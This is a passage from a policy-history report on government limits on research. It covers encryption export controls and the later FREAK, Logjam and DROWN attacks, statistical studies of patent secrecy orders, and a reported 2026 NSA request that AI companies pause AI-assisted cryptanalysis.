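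Under the export rules, some encryption business went abroad. A US bank wanted encryption equipment for its branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. RSA Data Security, the company behind the RC2 and RC4 ciphers, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software, which might turn out stronger than anything the company could easily export. An American firm could also sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and sell the result. These arrangements were legal and moved programming work to places where the NSA had less influence over it.

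The council put the total cost to companies at at least a few hundred million dollars a year, though it admitted that even the definition of a cost was unclear. Trusted Information Systems, a company that opposed the controls, had surveyed the market and counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Critics took this as proof that foreign competitors were filling the gap. The council was more doubtful. It read the brochures for some of the foreign products and found basic mistakes, such as keys that could be a single character long. It had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average, so the survey is evidence that encryption was easy to buy but doesn't establish that the products were secure.

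### The government gives way

The National Academies committee that wrote the 1996 report had 16 members, 13 of whom held security clearances. In 1980, members of the Public Cryptography Study Group had been asked to accept that the danger was real without seeing the evidence. The cleared members of the 1996 committee heard the secret evidence and concluded that the public could debate the policy well without it.

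The National Academies recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. Their committee said companies should be able to export products with 56-bit DES easily, because searching all the keys would take 65,536 times as long as with a 40-bit cipher, and DES had survived 20 years of public study. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only very well-funded attackers could break it. This proved too optimistic two years later, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that broke DES. The committee's broader judgment that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge" has held up better.

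In 1995 the Clinton administration offered to ease exports of stronger encryption software, with keys of up to 64 bits, if users deposited copies of their keys with an approved agent, from whom the authorities could obtain them. Few customers liked the idea of someone else holding a copy of their keys. At the end of 1996 the president moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Civilian encryption was no longer formally classed as a munition, but Bernstein still needed a license to post his code.

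The government allowed exports of 56-bit encryption at the end of 1998 and dropped most of the remaining controls in January 2000. Under the new rules, companies could sell consumer products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review. Anyone could post publicly available source code without a license as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. The AAUP noted that concerns about academic freedom remained, presumably because the government had loosened the licensing system without conceding that it had been wrong to license researchers.

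### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

In the 1990s, American servers with strong encryption had to communicate with foreign browsers that were allowed only weak encryption. Programmers solved this by having the browser list the ciphers it could use and the server pick one. The lists included special "export" ciphers with 40-bit keys or 512-bit public keys. Nobody needed these after 2000, but many servers accepted them for another 15 years.

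In March 2015, 20 years after Doligez broke 40-bit encryption at INRIA, researchers there and their colleagues announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a wireless router, could alter the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a programming mistake, several major browsers accepted this weak key even though they had requested a strong one. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 in rented computing time and read the traffic. About 26% of all secure web servers and nearly 10% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable when the attack was announced.

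Two months later, a partly overlapping team announced Logjam, an attack that does the same to the key exchange Diffie and Hellman had invented. This time the flaw was in the protocol's design, so it affected every major browser. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

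DROWN, announced in March 2016, had a wider reach because it could break connections that used modern encryption. It exploited servers that still accepted a 1995 version of the protocol with 40-bit export ciphers. The attacker records modern connections and sends altered pieces of them to a server using the old protocol, whose weakly encrypted replies gradually reveal the secret protecting a recorded connection. The attack takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, roughly the work of searching all 40-bit keys a thousand times, and cost the researchers $440 in rented computing. They estimated that 33% of all secure web servers were vulnerable. Many of these were vulnerable only because they shared a key with another server, often an email server, that accepted the old protocol.

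These shares measure how many servers an attacker could have targeted, not how many were attacked. To exploit FREAK or Logjam, an attacker also had to be on the network between the victim and the site, and browser makers fixed both fairly quickly. The export rules were only one of the causes. Engineers had 15 years to delete the old ciphers, and experts had known since the 1990s that the protocol behind DROWN had other serious flaws. But if the government had not required 512-bit export keys, attackers could not have tricked browsers into using them. When the National Research Council tried to assess the harms of the export rules in 1996, it could not have included this one because nobody knew about it.

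### What the delay was worth

The government used export controls to slow the spread of encryption and never claimed that they could stop it forever. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected their ability to read foreign communications to decline in any case. They wanted to slow that decline and to learn what American companies were building, since a company had to explain its product in detail to get a license.

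The council agreed that the rules had significantly delayed the spread of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and hardly any foreign company offered everyday software with encryption built in. People could download free programs such as PGP, but few did. The NSA depended heavily on picking interesting messages out of huge volumes of unencrypted traffic, which would become much harder if ordinary software encrypted everything automatically. The officials who pursued Zimmermann therefore had more reason for concern than it seemed, because 20 million copies of PGP abroad might hinder the agency even though two would not.

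The size of the delay is uncertain. Few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so some of the delay that officials credited to export controls was probably due to a lack of interest. The rules could also do little about the most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the council reported that some foreign targets already used encryption that was practically unbreakable. The rules mostly preserved access to the communications of smaller governments, companies and individuals who used whatever encryption came with their software.

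The public cannot check what the NSA learned from that access. The 13 committee members with clearances were in a better position to judge. They accepted that the intelligence was valuable and that the country would lose some of it if DES were more widely used, but they still recommended allowing DES exports.

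## Statistical studies of secrecy and later invention

The effects of patent secrecy orders are easier to measure than those of the encryption rules. Each order applies to one invention but not to similar ones, and the invention usually becomes public once the government lifts the order. Economists can then count how many later patents cite it as earlier work on the same problem.

These patent counts omit research published without a patent application, such as a mathematician's theorem, so they are a better guide to secrecy's effect on technology than to its effect on open science.

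### Wartime secrecy and later patents

In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. Any of the four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Orders were much more common in some fields than in others. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45% of those in cryptography and 38% of those in radar had been under an order. On November 30, 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

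Gross traced 6,353 of the secret applications to patents issued by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945, so his estimates do not directly measure the effects of secrecy on nuclear research.

The formerly secret patents received about 2.5 more citations than other patents of the same type and year, while the average patent received 4.6, probably because officials picked out important inventions. This selection would make secrecy look beneficial in a simple comparison, so Gross used differences in filing date. A secrecy order on an application from 1940 could last five years, but one on an application from the spring of 1945 could last only a few months. If reviewers chose inventions in the same way throughout the war, any change in the gap between secret and open patents should come from the length of the secrecy.

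The table covers inventors and companies without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. The last column compares secret patents with patents that officials reviewed but left open. The delays, however, are averages for all secret patents, including contractors' patents.

| Filing year | Extra wait for the patent | Difference in the chance of any later citation |
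|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 |

Secret patents with hardly any delay did better than open ones (+6.4 percentage points), as one would expect of important inventions, but those with a long delay did worse (−6.5 points). The difference of about 13 points is the estimated effect of the longer secrecy. The yearly figures are noisy, and only 1943 and 1945 differ from 1940 by clearly more than chance would explain. In total citations, the secret patents from 1945 did about 1.65 times as well as those from 1940.

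Companies' citations of their own earlier patents show no such pattern. That supports the result, because a company still knew about its own inventions when they were under a secrecy order. Reviewers may have changed their standards over time. They imposed secrecy on about 25% of the applications they evaluated in 1941 and 40% in 1945. If that means they became less selective, the real effect was larger than the estimate.

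A serious weakness of this result is that longer secrecy did no detectable harm to contractors' patents, or to all the patents taken together. Gross points out that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This explanation is sensible, but an effect found in only part of the sample is less certain than one found in the whole. The study also misses any inventions that built on these patents before February 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations on patents.

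### Secrecy orders since the war

Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act required secrecy orders to be renewed each year and let inventors appeal them, which they could not do during the war. Orders became much rarer. From 2005 to 2015, the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders and received 5.8 million applications, or about one order per 5,000 applications.

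Secrecy orders still accumulate because agencies keep renewing old ones. According to official figures posted by Aftergood, the government lifted only 40 in fiscal year 2024. The total at the end of that year was 6,471, up from the 5,909 that the Federation of American Scientists reported for 1993. For fiscal year 2025 there are only secondary sources. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives a total of 6,543, including 18 new orders on private inventors that year. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an essay evidently updated since its original date, lists 102 additions and 30 removals, which exactly account for the increase from the official 2024 total to 6,543.

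Few of the new secrecy orders come from the agencies that once worried cryptographers and nuclear physicists. Of the 674 orders imposed from 2020 to 2024, the NSA sponsored two and the Energy Department 23. Private inventors sometimes receive a large share of new orders, as in 2018, when they received 43 of the 85.

To measure the effect of the peacetime orders, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents from 1982 to 2000 that had been temporarily secret. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they studied the older public patents that the secret ones had built on. If an order hides a promising improvement to an antenna, fewer people should develop that antenna further.

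They matched these older patents with others of the same technology class and filing year. Both groups had gathered exactly the same number of citations by the time of the secrecy order, so they looked equally promising. The main comparison covers orders that lasted at least three years, with 505 older patents behind secret inventions and 1,244 behind open ones.

While the orders were in force, the secret group averaged 2.33 new citations and the open group 3.72. After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated a gap of 1.35 citations. They report this as a fall of about 40%, relative to the average for both groups combined. The gap is 36% of the open group's average, and a statistical model designed for counts gives a fall of 29% even on their own measure. Five years after the secret patents came out, the gap had widened to about 2.5 citations, so inventors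 had not caught up.

The same test found no detectable effect for secrecy orders lasting less than a year. Patents took about two years to be published anyway, so these short orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. This result makes it less likely that the gap comes from differences between the inventions rather than from secrecy. That explanation remains possible, because inventions that officials kept secret for three years or more were probably more military than those they released within months, and may have had fewer civilian successors even without secrecy.

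Some of the missing inventions may also have been secret. But citations fell in technology classes that had received no secrecy orders in the period, and they fell more sharply among companies without defense contracts than among defense contractors. Greater secrecy in the defense industry would not easily explain either result. This study is more convincing than the wartime one because it compares secrecy with openness directly and finds the effect in the full sample.

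### Lost inventions or different ones

De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe their result as a genuine reduction in the rate of invention, but they followed older patents, not the people who might have built on them. An engineer who never hears about a secret antenna may improve something else, and the study would count a missing follow-on invention even if that other work was just as useful. A fall of a third along one line of work could therefore be a much smaller fall across the field.

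In the wartime data, according to Gross, the technologies with the highest rates of secrecy were growing quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that secrecy may have had a limited effect on total invention. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because there is no clean group of unaffected technologies for comparison. The citation gap came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and it faded among later patents. Inventors seem to have returned to the hidden ideas after missing a few years of work on them.

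Company records come closer to showing a loss. Gross compared patenting by companies and other patent owners before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. His estimates imply that having all of its applications in a field made secret, rather than none, lowered an owner's chance of filing any patent in that field by 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and by 25 points in 1956–60. For owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the estimate for 1946–50 was 67 points. He again found no significant effect for contractors.

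Some patent owners moved to other fields, but others stopped patenting altogether. They may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, though Gross thinks this is unlikely because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones. The collapse in demand for military goods in 1945 is harder to rule out as an explanation. A company with mostly secret patents was probably making such goods, and might have left the field even if the Patent Office had published everything.

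The evidence on commercial use comes from one company. Gross searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials never reviewed were in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Secrecy seems to have delayed commercial use by a few years. Other products may have done the same jobs in the meantime, so it is unclear how much the delay harmed customers.

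Some evidence comes from a law that reduced secrecy. Starting in November 2000, it made most American patent applications public 18 months after filing, even if the patent had not yet been granted. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early disclosure, arguing that it would stifle invention. CEPR, a network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending rose instead. The rise in spending is useful evidence because a change in which patents people cite would not produce it. However, inventors kept their patent rights under this law, so it is not the exact opposite of a secrecy order, which blocks both publication and the patent.

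### Whether the technology stayed hidden

Secrecy kept wartime inventions out of print. Gross tracked how often 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war were used in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common, relative to words from open ones, than they had been before the war. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump in the books.

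The timing fits the end of the orders, but the end of the war also loosened other kinds of secrecy. Radar engineers working for the government could not have written freely about their work even if the Patent Office had never issued an order. The word count also covers only what people published, so it would not have detected what Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb.

The peacetime study leaves a similar gap. De Rassenfosse and colleagues regard the fall in citations as a sign that the orders achieved their purpose, since fewer people built on the hidden technology. But they excluded citations from foreign patents, so they mostly observed people whom the orders were not meant to hinder. The fall was clearest among inventors more than 1,000 kilometers away, who would have depended more on published patents. There were too few citations within 100 kilometers to detect a proportionally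 similar fall, so it isn't clear that nearby inventors escaped the effect.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses academic papers to study what happened when the First World War split scientists into two camps. Journals arrived late, organizers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. The share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately, so patriotism was probably not the main reason for the drop.

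Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The comparison is persuasive because both groups lived in the same country during the same war. The results were similar when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and the scientists who lost access did not die at unusually high rates.

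This evidence comes closer to measuring a real loss than the patent studies do, because it follows scientists' own output. The affected scientists also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. Part of the 30% gap could still be a gain for the biologists, if editors gave them space that biochemists would otherwise have filled. Losing access to nearly all recent work from half the scientific world is also much worse than losing access to a few secret papers.

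The quality of the missing research mattered a great deal. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers suffered at least twice the decline of those who had depended on the top 3%. A government could therefore do disproportionate damage by restricting only a few results, particularly if it picks the important ones, as the wartime patent reviewers did.

### Rules on dangerous pathogens

Restrictions on materials can affect research even when the results remain public. Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) studied publications on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after two American laws, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, tightened access to dangerous pathogens. According to CMU Portugal, a program linked to the university, they found that the cost of each paper rose two- to fivefold and that the laws restricted international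 collaboration. *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, in The Scientist, reports that anthrax research produced an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterward.

The rules probably account for only part of this fall in papers per dollar. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, the government greatly increased spending on defense against biological attacks. New money takes years to produce papers, and some of it pays for secure laboratories that produce none. Papers per dollar would likely have fallen even without new rules. Comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the spending.

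The figures also measure efficiency rather than the size of the field. With six times the money, anthrax researchers could have published slightly more papers than before even at the new, lower rate. Discover reports that the laws did not appear to deter new scientists from entering the field. This is some evidence against a large chilling effect, although generous funding may have attracted people whom the rules would otherwise have deterred.

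## The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research

In the fall of 2026, according to press reports, the NSA asked three American companies to pause research that used AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already found weaknesses in ciphers that help protect the internet. It is too early to count lost papers or patents, and most of what the public knows about the pause comes from anonymous sources.

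### What the companies found

Much of the internet's encryption still relies on public-key methods such as RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break them by using quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, has therefore approved replacements built on different mathematics. Switching to this post-quantum cryptography is slow, and many organizations thought they had years to do it.

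AI made the switch more urgent. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between AI companies and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

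On December 2 the NSA urged organizations that run national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. It described the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other government offices that day, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." Both descriptions can be true because even an attack that is years away endangers secrets sent now. The agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

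The fullest public account is a joint statement that OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) issued on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

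OpenAI and Anthropic found such weaknesses within months of each other, so a third company probably can too, and the secret may not last long. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both companies have unusually capable models and neither has disclosed whether they found the same flaw.

Many people confused these findings with papers that Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. The companies say the two are unrelated. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that the quantum attack Anthropic proposed would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use.

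### The request to pause

*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of that story, reports that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. The pause may therefore not have stopped all the research.

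Three days later, Reuters added Google to the list. In the version carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. OpenAI had also paused, though the story gives no month.

The press accounts do not fully agree. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had stopped. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to just before the December 2 warning, which is hard to reconcile with its report that Anthropic stopped in October. Anthropic's lattice papers also came out during its reported pause. Either the pause did not cover publication, or the company had permission.

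The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters's questions. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but the two companies cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had little reason to raise this argument if nobody had asked them to slow down.

One reason for the request was fear of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Stopping the research limits how much there is to steal, but protecting existing results still depends on the companies' own security, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened. A pause would help more if it would take further work to turn those results into a practical attack.

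It is also unclear how freely the companies agreed. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product has a strong reason to accept an NSA request, even if no law requires it to. The four companies that gave up centrifuge research in the 1960s were in a similar position.

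### The rules the agency is weighing

The NSA has shown the AI companies proposals for stricter rules. According to Reuters, these rules could require people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do secret work on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

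The agency is also considering a requirement that companies show it any significant code-breaking results they get with AI before they show anyone else. This resembles the review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, but that review was voluntary for authors.

The proposals would also limit what commercial customers can do with AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have already started adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards may be hard to design without obstructing defenders, because a cryptographer has to try to break a cipher to find out whether it is safe, and may ask a model for the same help as an attacker would.

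Reuters could not determine whether the government would make the proposals formal requirements, how widely they would apply, which agency would enforce them, or how the NSA would enforce a clearance rule. Its sources said the clearance proposal concerns the AI industry but did not make clear whether it would cover universities. Professors who use commercial models are customers, though, so limits on customers could restrict academic research even if the clearance rule did not.

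No existing law is an obvious basis for a clearance rule. The 2009 executive order on classification would not normally cover a result that a company's model found on the company's own computers, though a contract could change this. Export controls may fit better, because the companies are keeping these findings secret and may therefore not qualify for the fundamental research exemption. The government could then treat explaining the findings to a foreign employee as an export.

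### Two months against 90 days

One of Reuters's sources said the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If "nearly two months" means about 60 days, the pause has used up

60 / 90 = 2/3

of the American lead and left 30 days. Counting back 60 days from the Reuters story puts the start of the pause at about October 7. On the same arithmetic, the lead would be gone by about January 5, 2027.

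This comparison is only suggestive, because 90 days is how far Chinese models trail in general, while 60 days is the time lost on one subject. Anthropic could keep improving its models during the pause and recover some of the lost time by returning to cryptography with better ones. A Chinese company with an equally good model would still have to decide to look for the same weaknesses, and would need computing power and probably skilled cryptographers to find them.

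The numbers are also uncertain. Reuters did not name the sources of the 90-day estimates, and one anonymous source supplied the figure for lost time. Google's loss would be smaller, at most about five weeks by December 6. But the comparison could understate the danger, since a foreign government may already have secretly found the weaknesses. In that case the pause would protect nothing and would delay people trying to learn how serious they are.

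Reuters's other source said that some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and a clearance rule would force the companies to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. Nobody has reported this happening yet. Excluding foreign researchers could be a serious loss to the field, since some of its leading researchers, such as Adi Shamir, are not American.

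### What happens when experts cannot talk

The secrecy has already affected public discussion. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, observed that academic cryptographers had said very little about the undisclosed findings. Soghoian understood that people who knew the details had sworn secrecy and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. That risk would be a strong deterrent even without a legal penalty. However, many of the cryptographers may have been silent because nobody had told them anything.

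Others offered hints and guesses about the missing details. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume the worst about both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common public-key method. Faisal, by contrast, reports that RSA with 2,048-bit keys was not broken. The programmer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer the affected ciphers from the NSA's advice about which ones to replace. Foreign intelligence services can read the same advice, so it probably gave them some idea of where to look. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, since people cannot replace weak ciphers without being told which ones they are.

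The vague warning also caused alarm. Bitcoin, a digital currency that depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush to replace their encryption without enough testing and cause outages. If so, secrecy would also harm people who have nothing to do with cryptography research.

### Whether to slow the research

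Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sided with the government. In a December 6 podcast, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how companies conduct it and "who sees what when." The day before, OpenAI had signed the statement citing Goldwasser's case against slowing research. Altman may think a pause is unwise and still believe the government should have the final say. His support is not very strong evidence that the policy is sound, since OpenAI needs good relations with the officials who review its models.

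Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would carry out the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is very likely right in the long run, but the government may need the secret to last only until most important systems have switched to new ciphers, so even a year's delay could be valuable. But nobody outside the government and the companies can judge whether a pause in American research delays foreign discovery at all.

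He also distrusts giving the first look to an agency that both makes and breaks codes. Wheatley reports that he told Reuters outsiders can never tell if "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. Soghoian asks, without offering evidence, whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. Its public warning is only weak evidence against this, because the agency had less to gain from silence once two companies knew.

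Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on finding flaws would leave Americans more exposed to attack. One of his examples is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 that would have let the government hold copies of users' keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious weakness in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Under a first-look rule, a researcher who made a similar discovery with AI would have to tell the government before warning the public. But the Clipper chip was a new product that people could decline to use, whereas the ciphers at issue in 2026 are already in use, and publishing an attack before people replace them could do a great deal of harm.

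Goldwasser deals with this problem better because she separates discovery from disclosure. She supports closer coordination with national security agencies and accepts that researchers may need to withhold details while others fix their systems. But she opposes slowing the research itself, since people trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. However, Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that independent experts also think research controls would hurt national security.

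Continued research would produce results that China could steal before people replaced the weak ciphers. Restricting the work to a small, well-guarded group that reports its findings to the government could reduce that risk. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a similar arrangement, so the two sides may disagree more about who may take part and who controls the results than about whether research should continue.

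## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The 2026 pause is unfinished, so its entries are provisional. The row on patent secrecy orders summarizes statistics on thousands of inventions, while each of the other rows summarizes the history of one restriction.

| Case | Subject | Who decided | How long | What ended or loosened it | Best-evidenced cost | Best-evidenced benefit |
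|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | Physics papers on uranium | Physicists, through a committee that advised journals | 1940–45 | The end of the war, after which a law took over | Secrecy inside the bomb project delayed thermal diffusion | Germany never saw the American figure for carbon, though this probably changed little |
| Atomic Energy Act | All data on nuclear weapons, fissile material and nuclear power | Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission | Since 1946, though mostly until the 1950s for basic science and civilian power | Scientists' reviews, then demand from power companies | Outsiders could do little reactor research | Probably some delay to foreign weapons programs, which later releases helped |
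| Fusion | Magnetic fusion and pellet fusion | The Commission, later the Energy Department | 1951–58 for magnetic fusion, 1960s–1993 for most pellet fusion | Slow progress in magnetic fusion, foreign publication in pellet fusion | Foreign groups repeated American work | A method close to hydrogen bomb design stayed out of open journals until 1976 |
| Isotope separation | Centrifuges and some laser methods | American and European governments | Since 1960 | Still in force | Four American companies stopped their centrifuge research | Probably slower access to the most efficient centrifuges |
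| Academic cryptography | Grants, papers and patents | The NSA, mostly by persuasion | 1975–89 | Growth of open research, at home and abroad | Delays of two to six months and a few abandoned papers | A code-breaking method stayed secret for about 16 years |
| Encryption exports | Software with strong encryption | The State Department, then the Commerce Department | Until 2000 | Pressure from industry, and lawsuits | Leftover weak ciphers exposed web servers to attack 15 years later | Slower spread of encryption abroad |
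| Patent secrecy orders (statistical) | Individual inventions | The Patent Office, at the request of defense agencies | Months to decades | The end of the war in 1945; since then, agencies' decisions not to renew | About a third fewer new citations of the patents behind secret inventions | Wartime inventions stayed out of print until 1945 |
| AI code-breaking (unfinished) | AI research on breaking encryption | The NSA, by request | Since about October 2026 | Nothing yet | Nearly two months of lost work at Anthropic, according to one anonymous source | None known |

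The evidence for benefits is generally weaker than the evidence for harms. The evidence for benefits is strongest for the encryption export rules, because most members of the panel that studied them had seen the secret evidence.

### Whether restrictions start too wide

The Atomic Energy Act is the clearest example of a restriction that started too wide. Congress gave up trying to separate basic science from its uses, and the Commission then spent years releasing information that few people thought dangerous. Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, describes the dilemma officials face. Classifying a whole subject creates so many secrets that they obstruct industry and even other defense work, but classifying only the critical facts requires cutting them out of a science in which everything is connected. Galison compares the second approach to making a picture unreadable by removing the vital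 pixels one at a time.

His example is electromagnetic separation, a wartime method of enriching uranium. In 1946 the government released the physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum. By 1952 it had released engineering designs for single separation units, as long as nobody identified them as parts of the production plant, a connection that was by then the main secret. However, a later release does not prove that a fact was harmless when officials first withheld it. Carbon's neutron absorption, for example, mattered much more in 1940 than it did ten years later.

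Galison also estimates that the classified literature is five to ten times the size of the open literature in libraries. This is probably too high as a measure of existing documents, because he estimates that about 7.5 billion secret pages are in storage, the same as his figure for the Library of Congress. The larger ratios come from comparing how fast the two collections grow, and from comparing four million people with security clearances to 500,000 college professors. Most of those four million presumably do not write scientific papers.

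Little of this secret literature is likely to be nuclear science. Galison cites a 1995 estimate of 280 million classified pages at the Energy Department, or about 4% of his total. In 2001, more than 99% of classification actions were derivative, meaning that someone reused information already secret. His total is therefore better evidence of how secrecy spreads from document to document than of how much science the public is missing.

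Some restrictions were narrow at first. Breit's committee in 1940 reviewed papers on one subject, and Inman wanted controls on only a "central core" of cryptography. Under later Energy Department rules, a new method of isotope separation stays open until it shows a reasonable chance of producing useful amounts of fissile material. Quist calls this classifying a technology at "adolescence." The government waits because it needs ideas from universities and companies, but Galison points out that by then the journal articles have been published and the students trained. The United States had much the same problem in 1960, when it classified centrifuges just after Zippe had described one in open reports.

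The difficulty of separating basic from applied knowledge explains nuclear law better than it explains the encryption rules. The State Department could distinguish Bernstein's paper from his code, at least after he sued. Its rules were too broad in a different way, because they led distributors to remove harmless identity checks from Kerberos.

### What makes governments loosen restrictions

Industry's needs and foreign publications have often led governments to loosen restrictions. Power companies wanted reactor data in the 1950s, and software companies wanted to export strong encryption in the 1990s. The Energy Department released most of its pellet fusion research after foreign scientists had published much of the same work. Galison believes that historians, activists and scientists would not have won even the limited declassification of the Clinton years without pressure from industry.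 He does not test this judgment, but it fits the reactor and encryption cases well.

Centrifuges are the best counterexample. In 1960 German researchers had already published a good deal and American companies wanted to enter the business, yet the government tightened its controls. Officials evidently cared more about how close the technology was to a bomb. Foreign publication can also take a long time to have an effect, as it did after Rudakov described indirect drive in 1976. Thousands of wartime patent applications were released in November 1945 because the war was over, not because of much pressure from industry or foreigners.

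Restrictions can also tighten again, especially after a spy scandal. In 1999, allegations of Chinese espionage led the Energy Department to impose new security measures on its laboratories, including some that did no secret work. At a workshop that November, recorded in the Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the department's head of classification said that laboratory scientists were publishing fewer unclassified papers, which he took as a sign of a chilling effect. He gave no figures, and he had a stake in the openness policy that the scandal had stalled.

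The historians Mario Daniels and John Krige see export controls as growing over the long term. They note in *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), replying to reviewers of their book, that the index to the Commerce Department's control list grew from about 8 pages in the late 1950s to 78 in 2022. One reviewer, the historian Mark Wilson, objects that earlier studies found cycles of tightening and loosening. The length of the index is weak evidence because a longer list may just be more precise. During the Cold War every export needed some kind of license, although in 1979 more than 95% went out under a general license that required no individual approval. The spread of controls from companies to universities and to conversations with foreigners is stronger evidence for Daniels and Krige's view.

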